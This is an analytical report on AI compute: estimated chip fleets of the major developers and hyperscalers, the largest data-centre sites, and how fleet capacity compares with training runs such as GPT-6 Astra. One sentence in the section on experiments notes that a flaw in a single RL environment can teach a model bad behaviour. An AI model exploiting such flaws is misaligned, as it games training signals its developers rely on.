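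Using an average delay can also understate how many chips are running. Suppose the stock of chips triples in a year, and two-thirds of new chips wait a full year while the rest start immediately. At the end of the year, 56% of all the chips sold are running. If every chip had instead waited eight months, the same average delay, only 48% would be. The uneven delay leaves more chips running because some chips from the latest and largest deliveries start immediately.

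Differences in date, coverage and installation explain most of the disagreement between published totals:

| Total, in millions of H100e | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 | Published in January 2026 | Chips sold |
| About 20 | End of 2025 | Chips sold |
| 12 to 16 | End of 2025 | Chips running, if installation takes two quarters or one |
| 5.2 | 31 March 2026 | Chips running at the sites that Epoch AI has mapped |

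The lowest total for chips sold, 15 million H100 equivalents, comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published on 8 January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. This total probably leaves out the last quarter of 2025, because Epoch AI later put sales up to the third quarter at about 16 million. The rise from 15 to 20 million therefore mostly reflects three more months of sales, not a correction.

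Only the 5.2 million figure is built up from individual data centres. Epoch AI estimates each site's electrical capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then converts it into H100e using the efficiency of the chips that the owner mostly buys. If installation takes three months, all 20.2 million H100e sold through 2025 were running by the end of March 2026, and the 5.2 million at the mapped sites were only 26% of the total. Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first, so its method works well for finding record-size data centres but cannot yet confirm the world total.

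Ownership figures for 2026 are less settled because Epoch AI's first-quarter data were not final when it calculated the hyperscalers' share. Extrapolating the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reported in November gives a total stock of AI chips sold of about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. The estimates for the end of 2025 remain the firmest basis for comparing companies.

### Google's fleet and DeepMind's part of it

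Google, for example, owns far more chips than its AI laboratory uses. Epoch AI gives each uncertain quantity a range, draws many random combinations from the ranges, and calculates the result for each. Its headline figure is the median of these results, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Multiplying medians calculated this way gives a close but not exact result.

At the end of 2025, Google owned NVIDIA chips equivalent to 1.23 million H100s and TPUs equivalent to 3.73 million. The median estimate for the whole fleet is 4.98 million H100 equivalents, with an interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million. Epoch AI assumes that chips take between half a quarter and two quarters to install. Because the fleet had nearly quadrupled during the year, even a delay of about one quarter leaves only 69% of it running, or 3.42 million H100 equivalents, with an interval of 2.62 to 4.55 million.

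Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, shares this running fleet with Google Cloud's customers and with products such as search, advertising and maps. According to Google's chief financial officer, about half of the company's machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud in 2025. The cloud half is not entirely separate from DeepMind, because it also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI estimates that work related to DeepMind took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

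DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

Multiplying the running fleet of 3.42 million by DeepMind's share of 0.46 gives 1.57 million, close to the model's median of 1.58 million (interval 1.01 to 2.55 million). DeepMind therefore used a little under half of Google's running fleet, and about a third of what Google owned.

Little direct evidence supports either the 35% or the 57%. Epoch AI estimates an upper limit for the cloud share by comparing Google with its rivals. Google probably sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did, and Anthropic probably used under 1 million H100e to serve all its customers. Gemini's business users therefore probably needed less than 1 million of the 1.6 to 2 million H100e in the cloud half.

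For the internal half, Epoch AI looks at what Google's parent, Alphabet, spends on "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research. This came to $16.8 billion in 2025, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. Google also pays less for computing than OpenAI, because it uses its own chips and no cloud company takes a profit. DeepMind could therefore have had about as much capacity for research as OpenAI, roughly 1 million H100e. But the $16.8 billion also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and Alphabet does not say how much of it paid for computing.

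The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of Google's total capacity. That is hard to reconcile with the chief financial officer's statement. If half of the capacity went to the cloud and 40% to DeepMind's training, only 10% would remain for running Gemini in consumer products and for all AI in search and advertising. Either SemiAnalysis's figure is too high or the two sources measure capacity differently.

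Google could remove most of the uncertainty in the estimate by publishing DeepMind's share of its running chips. The upper end of the interval for that share is 2.1 times the lower end, compared with only 1.4 times for the number of chips Google owns, so better chip counts would not narrow the estimate much.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI publishes its electrical capacity, which makes its fleet easier to estimate. It gives a figure of 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, and the main uncertainty is whether this covers only the computing equipment or also cooling and other parts of the facility. Epoch AI considers it 90% likely that the figure covers only the computing equipment, partly because the broader reading could imply little more than 1 million H100e, surprisingly few for what OpenAI spent. After small allowances for rounding and reporting errors, the model uses a median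 of 1.95 gigawatts.

An H100 takes about 1,275 watts including its share of the server, and networking and other computing equipment add 14%, for a total of about 1,450 watts. A Blackwell GB200 takes about 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, and about 1,210 if they are GB200s.

OpenAI rents mostly NVIDIA chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of chips as NVIDIA's sales shortly before. At the end of 2025, this meant roughly 1.5 H100s or similar chips for every Blackwell chip. That mix gives about 945 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt, so 1,950 megawatts would support 1.84 million H100e. The full model also includes OpenAI's older, less efficient A100s and gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100e, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

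OpenAI's cloud spending provides a check independent of power. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, it reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 1.64 million H100e, which is also the median of Epoch AI's spending model. The model's interval is wider, from 1.14 to 2.41 million. The price is plausible, though slightly above the $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis found for long contracts in August 2025.

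The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000. Part of the difference may come from rounding, since OpenAI gave its capacity at that time to only one decimal place, as 0.6 gigawatts. Both estimates probably exclude the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including those chips could raise the estimates by as much as about 25%.

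### Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI

The documentation by Epoch AI gives these estimates for the five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Capacity used, in millions of H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip purchases and a division of its fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power |
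| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip purchases and a division of its fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Company statements about two sites |

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a leaked OpenAI memo for investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small, and Epoch AI widened the uncertainty interval to allow for errors. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 980 for its NVIDIA chips and TPUs. At the average of about 865 H100e per megawatt, Anthropic's total is 1.19 million H100e.

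Data on Amazon's data centres support the estimate that Anthropic's total capacity is more than 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus of Project Rainier, an Amazon programme for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. A second site in Mississippi may have added 200,000 H100e. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips, or about 660,000 H100e. If Trainium2 supplied half of Anthropic's capacity, the estimate is about right.

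Anthropic's cloud spending fits less well with its estimated 1.19 million H100e. It reportedly spent $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which implies an annual rate of almost $11 billion by the end of 2025 if growth was smooth. That is about $1.03 per H100e per hour, compared with $1.60 for OpenAI by the same calculation. At OpenAI's rate, Anthropic could have paid for about 770,000 H100e, which is below the lower end of the estimate's interval. Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than NVIDIA's chips, and much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, which could explain the gap. Even so, the spending figures make the upper half of the interval less likely than the lower half.

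Meta's figure, like Google's, depends on judgement. Meta owned 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 1.72 million were running. Its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, shared them with the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI attributes about 52% to the laboratory and adds a small amount of rented capacity. It calls the range behind the 52%, from 33% to 80%, rough and "vibe-sy". SemiAnalysis also attributed about half of Meta's additions in 2025 to the laboratory, but Meta has not published how it splits its hardware.

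SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the best documented of the five, because nearly all its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, and its parent company, SpaceX, has disclosed what is there. Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 Blackwell chips, and the first part of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s. Together these equal 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds an estimate for rented and smaller sites. Its September 2026 announcement gave a total of 615,000. The 635,000 figure comes from a model that includes a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's next phase was already running.

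### What the remaining chips do

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running capacity if installation takes one quarter, and 51% if it takes two. But the 51% doesn't account for the longer delay also reducing the running fleets of Google and Meta. If those two companies had the lowest shares of running chips in Epoch AI's ranges, DeepMind would have about 1.26 million H100e and Meta's laboratory about 0.84 million. The five would then have about 5.7 million of 12 million, or 47%. They therefore probably used less than half under either assumption, but the margin is small if installation takes two quarters.

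At least 6 million H100e, and perhaps 10 million, were used for other work. Recommender systems are among the largest of these uses. Meta probably used about 0.8 million H100e for recommender systems and other established products. Google also uses AI chips to select advertisements, rank content and translate text, and its advertising business is about as large as Meta's. Many recommender systems now use transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, so they can run on the same chips as chatbots.

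Cloud companies also rent chips to thousands of other firms, some of which train their own models or run models whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI lists smaller developers of language models, image and sound generation, biology and robotics among the likely uses, but does not estimate how much of the remaining capacity each takes up. It also says it is unclear whether hyperscalers devote more capacity to cloud customers, to their own laboratories or to their other products.

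The figures for hardware owned and hardware used overlap. A TPU that Google rents to Anthropic is part of both Google's owned fleet and the capacity Anthropic uses, so adding Google's 5 million H100e to Anthropic's 1.2 million would count it twice.

### Changes during 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 holds about 280,000 H100e, almost half of SpaceXAI's capacity at the end of 2025, so adding SpaceXAI's December 2025 fleet to Anthropic's mid-2026 fleet would count it twice. By the middle of 2026, SpaceX had expanded its two sites to about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI kept about 1.1 million of these, or fewer if Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 is large. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 SpaceX chips, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, from October 2026.

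These deals also make cloud bills a less reliable guide to capacity. Google is to pay $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour, nearly three times what OpenAI appears to have paid in late 2025. Anthropic also bought expensive capacity, with about $5 billion of its third-quarter computing coming from short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes this figure from the company's amended filing for its stock-market listing.

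Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on chips, power and data-centre infrastructure that quarter, up from $5.6 billion in the previous one, according to 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing. That would pay for 1 million H100e at $4.50 per H100e-hour, or 4.4 million at the $1.03 implied by Anthropic's 2025 bills.

Power is again a better basis for estimating Anthropic's fleet. According to 金融界, Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. It had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, if OpenAI's memo was right. The additional 2.1 gigawatts would support about 1.6 million H100e if all the new chips were Trainium2, or about 2.5 million if they were GB200s, which would bring the fleet to between about 2.8 and 3.7 million H100e. The total would be lower if the 3.5 gigawatts include cooling,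 and higher if many of the added chips are newer ones such as Trainium3.

OpenAI has published no comparable figure for 2026. Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing during the year, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple, which would mean over 5 million H100e by the end of the year. That inference depends on each dollar buying at least as much computing as before. Newer chips make this plausible, but Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. Outside forecasts have also tended to be high. In May, some analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by December, well above the 3.5 gigawatts in Anthropic's filing.

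Anthropic has also begun to lease chips and buildings directly instead of renting finished capacity from a cloud company. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the programme, called Anthropic Direct, as a way to depend less on suppliers that are also competitors. Its first site opened in 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). In the first half of that year, the company spent $482 million on property and equipment, but by 30 June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun.

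Such commitments are not evidence of a large fleet today. Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic arranges computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, and that the leases start between 2026 and 2028. Its agreement with Amazon is for up to 5 gigawatts but provides only about 1 gigawatt of Trainium chips by the end of 2026.

### The largest single sites

A company's AI hardware is spread over many sites, so the capacity of the largest site is a separate measure. Epoch AI estimates that the record capacity for a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. This estimate is based on only ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied their sizes and dates within plausible errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

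| Date | Largest site | Owner | Capacity, in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | about 1.1 million (projected) |

Epoch AI had observed the sites up to May 2026 and projected their later capacity. For record-holders, it expects its capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, and its dates within three months. In the middle of the year, it reported 1.4 million H100e for the two Colossus sites combined. Subtracting the 280,000 at Colossus 1 leaves about 1.1 million for Colossus 2, which agrees with the projection. Three other sites were due to reach about 1 million H100e by mid-November 2026: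 Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, run by the developer QTS.

The capacity of the largest site may rise more slowly for about a year. Epoch AI expects no site to exceed Colossus 2 by much until the second half of 2027, although Colossus 2 could grow to about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. Google's Goodnight site is due to reach 2 million in October 2027, and Cedar Rapids 3.5 million a month later. Meta's Hyperion would follow with 3.7 million in January 2028. That would bring the largest site's capacity most of the way back to the earlier trend, but all these sites are more likely to be finished late than early.

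The largest data centre need not be the largest training cluster, because its owner may divide the chips between several jobs, but one run may sometimes occupy most of a site. OpenAI used at least 100,000 chips in Texas for GPT-6 Astra, equivalent to at least 250,000 H100s. Abilene was the only Stargate campus running in Texas in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its capacity was equivalent to 250,000 H100s in March and 510,000 in late May. The Astra run may therefore have used the whole campus or only half of it, depending on when it took place.

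## The gap between one training run and a whole fleet

If every chip in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had worked on a single training run for 100 days, the fleet would have delivered about six times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. All the AI chips then running in the world would have delivered 58 times the computation used for Astra. Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Compared with a run of exactly that size, OpenAI's fleet would have delivered 59 times as much computation, and the world's chips 547 times as much. The gap is therefore 0.8 orders of magnitude between GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's fleet, and 2.7 between a 10²⁶ FLOP run and all the world's AI chips. The larger fleets of December 2026 probably add 0.4 to 0.5 orders of magnitude to both figures.

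### What one H100 contributes

A reasonable baseline for the capacity formula is the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, a utilisation of 40%, and a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. One H100e then delivers:

9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

The 16-bit speed is the cautious choice, and 40% utilisation is in the middle of the usual range for large runs. OpenAI reportedly took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, so 100 days is an ordinary length for a training run.

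Dividing a training run's total FLOP by 3.4 × 10²¹ gives the number of H100e needed to complete it in 100 days. GPT-6 Astra, estimated at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in Our World in Data's chart, would need about 275,000. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000.

OpenAI's account of the hardware roughly matches the larger number. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman describes Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, which would equal at least 253,000 H100e if they were GB200s. This match is weak evidence about Astra's true size, because outside estimates were probably based on the same statement.

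Halving the 8-bit rating to get a 16-bit speed understates the speed of some chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), chips with no 8-bit mode enter the H100e count at their 16-bit speed, so halving that figure gives only half their real speed. The error in the total is small because these are mostly older chips, and the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, leaving about two-thirds of its capacity less than a year old at the end of that year. Applying the same 40% to NVIDIA's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium is a cruder simplification, since Epoch AI cautions that chips with the same rating have different strengths and weaknesses.

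### The fleets of December 2025

Multiplying each pool of running chips by 3.4 × 10²¹ gives the following:

| Chips running at the end of 2025 | Millions of H100e | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra | Multiple of a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single site (New Carlisle, Indiana) | 0.47 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.3 | 41 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 5.7 | 54 |
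| OpenAI | 1.74 | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 6.3 | 59 |
| All of Google | 3.42 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 12 | 117 |
| The five hyperscalers | 11.4 | 3.9 × 10²⁸ | 41 | 390 |
| The world | 16 | 5.5 × 10²⁸ | 58 | 547 |

The pools overlap, so adding them up would count some chips twice. For example, most of OpenAI's chips belong to Microsoft and Oracle, so the hyperscalers' total also includes them.

For individual companies, Epoch AI's published intervals give the main uncertainty in the number of chips. OpenAI's fleet could have delivered between 4.5 and 8.0 times Astra's computation, and Google's between 9.5 and 17 times. DeepMind's range is 3.7 to 9.3 times, so it may have had more capacity than OpenAI.

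The hyperscalers' 11.4 million H100e is a rougher estimate. It is 71% of the world's 16 million running H100e, because the five firms owned 71% of the chips sold, according to Epoch AI. This assumes that the hyperscalers were running the same share of their chips as everyone else. However, Google and Meta, whose fleets Epoch AI modelled separately, were running only about 70% of their chips, compared with 79% worldwide. If the other three firms were also running 70%, the hyperscalers had about 10 million H100e running and could have delivered 37 times Astra's computation rather than 41.

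The figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets also cover different kinds of chips. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to Microsoft's own customers. Anthropic's figure includes such chips because Anthropic pays for them, although it may not be able to move them to training. They made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total in 2025. Without them, its fleet could have delivered 3.9 times Astra's computation instead of 4.3 times.

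The same ratios can be expressed as training times. OpenAI's whole fleet would have needed 16 days to do Astra's training computation. All the chips running worldwide would have needed 41 hours, and less than four and a half hours for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, if that many chips could work on one model at all.

There was hardly any gap at a single site. New Carlisle, the largest site in December 2025, could have delivered only 1.7 times Astra's computation in 100 days. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, where Astra probably trained, had the equivalent of about 250,000 H100 chips from late December until at least the end of March, according to Epoch AI's data. Training Astra there would have required all of them for 110 days. The sixfold headroom of OpenAI's fleet therefore came almost entirely from chips at other sites.

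### The fleets of late 2026

No one has published a complete set of fleet estimates for late 2026, but the available projections are enough to repeat the calculation roughly:

| Chips running in late 2026 | Millions of H100e | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra | Multiple of a 10²⁶ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single site (Colossus 2, projected) | 1.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 4.0 | 38 |
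| Anthropic | 2.8 to 3.7 | 1.0 to 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 10 to 13 | 96 to 126 |
| OpenAI, if its fleet tripled in 2026 | 5.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 19 | 178 |
| The five hyperscalers, if they still own 71% | 28 | 9.6 × 10²⁸ | 100 | 960 |
| The world | 40 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 145 | 1,370 |

Anthropic's range is based on its expected 3.5 gigawatts. OpenAI's figure is less certain because it is based on the company's spending plan. Manufacturers will have sold roughly 50 million H100e by the end of December, and about 40 million of those will be running by then if installation takes one quarter.

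On these figures, OpenAI's headroom over its own largest run has grown from 0.8 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, or from about 6 times to about 20 times. A leading developer could probably now make its largest run at least ten times larger, whereas the fleet of December 2025 allowed only a several-fold increase.

Headroom has also grown at OpenAI's main site, Abilene, which Epoch AI projected would reach 1.0 million H100e in November 2026. PC Gamer reported 400,000 chips for Astra's successor. If these are GB200s, they would provide almost exactly that capacity, so the two figures may well describe the same expansion. Under the baseline assumptions, that many chips would deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, or 3.7 times Astra's total.

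### Which date to use

For the world total, it is a mistake to compare Astra, released in September 2026, with the fleet of December 2025. There are two ways to correct this, and both give a gap about twice as large as the 58 in the first table. The first is to compare the December fleet with the largest run known at that date, Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The world's chips could have delivered 109 times that amount. The second is to compare Astra with the fleet of September 2026. Assuming 2.6-fold growth a year and a one-quarter delay, about 33 million H100e were running by then, enough for nearly 120 times Astra's computation.

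For OpenAI, the gap depends on when it trained Astra, which it has not said. The growth of the Abilene campus limits the possible dates. If OpenAI used the whole campus from the day it reached 250,000 H100e, on about 24 December 2025, the run would have ended in mid-April at the baseline speed. If it waited for the next expansion in late May and used all 510,000 H100e, the run would have ended in mid-July. In the first case, OpenAI had its December 2025 fleet when it decided how large to make the run, so the sixfold ratio is a fair measure of what it left unused. In the second case, if the fleet was growing threefold a year, it would have been perhaps 1.6 times as large when training began as in December, and the ratio would have been about 10.

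To estimate how much larger OpenAI's next run could be, the appropriate ratio is that of the fleet at the time of that run to the largest run to date, rather than either of these. For late 2026, it is about 19.

### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time, with everything else at the baseline for December 2025, moves the multiples of Astra as follows:

| Change to the baseline | OpenAI's fleet | The world | Shift in orders of magnitude |
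|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 58 | |
| 8-bit training, twice as fast | 13 | 116 | +0.30 |
| 8-bit training, 26% to 50% faster | 8.0 to 9.5 | 73 to 87 | +0.10 to +0.18 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 3.2 | 29 | −0.30 |
| Utilisation of 50% | 7.9 | 73 | +0.10 |
| A run of 60 days | 3.8 | 35 | −0.22 |
| A run of 180 days | 11 | 105 | +0.26 |
| Installation takes two quarters | little change | 44 | −0.12 |
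| Installation takes no time | little change | 73 | +0.10 |
| Fleet of September 2026 | 14 | about 120 | +0.31 to +0.36 |
| Astra took twice the estimate | 3.2 | 29 | −0.30 |
| Astra took half the estimate | 13 | 116 | +0.30 |

Of the assumptions about hardware and its use, duration has the largest effect. A 180-day run delivers three times as much compute as a 60-day run. Duration is also the only one of these assumptions a developer can freely choose, at least up to the limit of about nine months. Utilisation has the next largest effect, with a run at 50% delivering 2.5 times as much compute as one at 20%. Large pretraining runs seldom fall as low as 20%, but a run with a lot of reinforcement learning might, because generating attempts uses a chip's arithmetic capacity inefficiently.

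Installation time matters least, changing the world total by a factor of 1.7 between no delay and a half-year delay. It barely affects OpenAI's figure, which is based on the company's statement of the power it was already using. For OpenAI, the delay changes only the mix of chips, because a longer delay means that fewer of those added in 2025 were efficient Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI explains.

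The 8-bit row overstates the uncertainty about OpenAI, because part of the effect cancels out. OpenAI's statement allows a comparison in chips alone. Astra used at least 253,000 H100e, and the fleet of December 2025 was 6.9 times that figure. Number format and utilisation don't affect the ratio if the larger run uses the same format as Astra and is equally efficient.

The 13 in the 8-bit row assumes that Astra trained in 8-bit arithmetic at double speed, so that its run took only 54 days. A 100-day run on the whole fleet would then use 6.9 times as many chips for 1.84 times as long, making it 12.7 times as large. Switching the calculation to 8-bit does not change the amount of unused hardware, but it shortens the calculated run from an ordinary length to one that OpenAI could have extended. For a developer such as Google, which has disclosed neither its chips nor its format, the factor of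 two does not cancel.

If all the assumptions erred in the same direction, which is unlikely, the world's fleet could have delivered as little as 13 times Astra's computation (with 20% utilisation, a 60-day run and two quarters for installation) or as much as about 330 times (with 50% utilisation, a 180-day run, the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic and no delay). The range for OpenAI's fleet would be 1.9 to 28 times. It is more realistic to treat the errors as independent and combine them, along with the uncertainty about Astra's size, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a margin of about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of three, in either direction.

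A factor of three is large, but the choice of run and fleet matters more. Astra used 9.4 times as much computation as a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and the world had 9.2 times as many chips running as OpenAI. Each choice therefore changes the headroom by a factor of more than nine, and neither change comes from measurement error.

### Why 0.8 and 2.7 are both right

Multiplying the smallest developer-level ratio for OpenAI by those two factors gives the largest ratio in the December 2025 table (6.3 × 9.2 × 9.4 ≈ 547). Two people who agree on all the chip and FLOP counts can therefore still quote gaps that differ by a factor of nearly 90.

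The lower figure measures how much larger OpenAI could have made its record run with the chips it already controlled. This is the right comparison for predicting the next record, because no developer can use its rivals' chips or those used to recommend videos. The higher figure compares the training of a typical leading model with the whole world's AI hardware. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 0.2% of the world's AI chips for 100 days. Anthropic gave 10²⁶ only as a ceiling for most of its 2026 models, so the true share is lower.

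The world's fleet could have delivered 58 times Astra's computation, and OpenAI's fleet could have delivered 59 times a 10²⁶ FLOP run. These multiples are similar by coincidence, because Astra used about nine times 10²⁶ FLOP and the world's fleet has about nine times the capacity of OpenAI's. A claim that "there is room for a run sixty times larger" could therefore refer to either comparison. One company could in principle have attempted a run sixty times larger than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with its own chips, but a run sixty times larger than Astra would have needed about nine times as much computation and taken every AI chip in the world.

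Even within one company, the gap can depend heavily on which training run is compared with the fleet. Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could have delivered at least 41 times the computation used to train most of its 2026 models. Anthropic has not published the training compute for Mythos, but outside guesses range from 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would lower the ratio to somewhere between 14 and 4. Anthropic's fleet was probably larger relative to a typical Claude training run than OpenAI's was relative to Astra, but possibly smaller relative to Anthropic's own largest run.

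All these ratios compare one run with a whole fleet, but a fleet can carry many runs. In 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. A generous estimate would assume 30 such models, each trained with as much computation as Astra, for a total of 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The chips running at the end of 2025 could have delivered that in 52 days, so even the final training runs of every leading model combined leave most of the hardware's time for other uses.

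## Why developers spend only part of their capacity on one run

Developers use only a minority of their chips for their largest training runs because they also need chips for other work, which has often brought larger gains for the same computation. In 2024, OpenAI spent only about a tenth of its research computing budget on the final training runs for its released models. Better algorithms have also let developers improve their models without enlarging their runs. The fact that developers could do larger runs but haven't is therefore weak evidence that such runs would bring little benefit.

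### The other uses of the chips

Before a large run, researchers train many small models to test ideas, such as a new mixture of training text, and repeat the promising tests at larger sizes. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, considers such experiments essential before a long and costly run. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data, such as problems and solutions, for training later models. RL needs its own trials. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments (sets of tasks with scoring rules), and according to 机器之心, a flaw in even one can teach a model bad behaviour.

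Inference, or running the model for customers, can easily take more arithmetic in total than training. It takes about a third as much arithmetic per token, so it matches pretraining once customers have used about three times as many tokens as the pretraining data contained. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens.

A larger run usually also makes inference more expensive. If a developer increases parameters and data in equal proportion, a run with four times the computation produces a model with twice the parameters, and each answer costs about twice as much to generate. This gives developers a reason to train smaller models for most of their customers.

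Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, which draws on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research and development computing and $2.7 billion for inference. Inference took about 40% of the combined total. Transformer cites an estimate of 44% for OpenAI.

### Final runs in the research budget

Final training runs are a small part of R&D computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D computing costs when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

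| Developer | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The R&D totals for the two Chinese firms come from their listing documents. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs themselves, including post-training. They matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, since a developer pays for a model's research months before its release. They then converted each model's training compute into dollars:

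cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimates for most models use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip, a utilisation of 15 to 35% in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. Across the full ranges of utilisation and price, the cost varies from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

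MiniMax's share is the least certain. Estimates of the training cost of its video model Hailuo 02 range from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, MiniMax's share would be about half. Z.ai's true share is probably below 12.3%, because its reported R&D total covers only fees to outside computing providers, not hardware of its own.

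The share of spending that goes to final runs also understates their share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's other R&D achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would have used about 18% of the FLOP instead of 9.6%. Large runs that never led to a release count as other R&D here, which further lowers the share attributed to final runs.

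Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. There is better evidence that developers spend most of their R&D computing budgets on something other than final runs. All three companies did so, even though OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times the size of either Chinese firm's.

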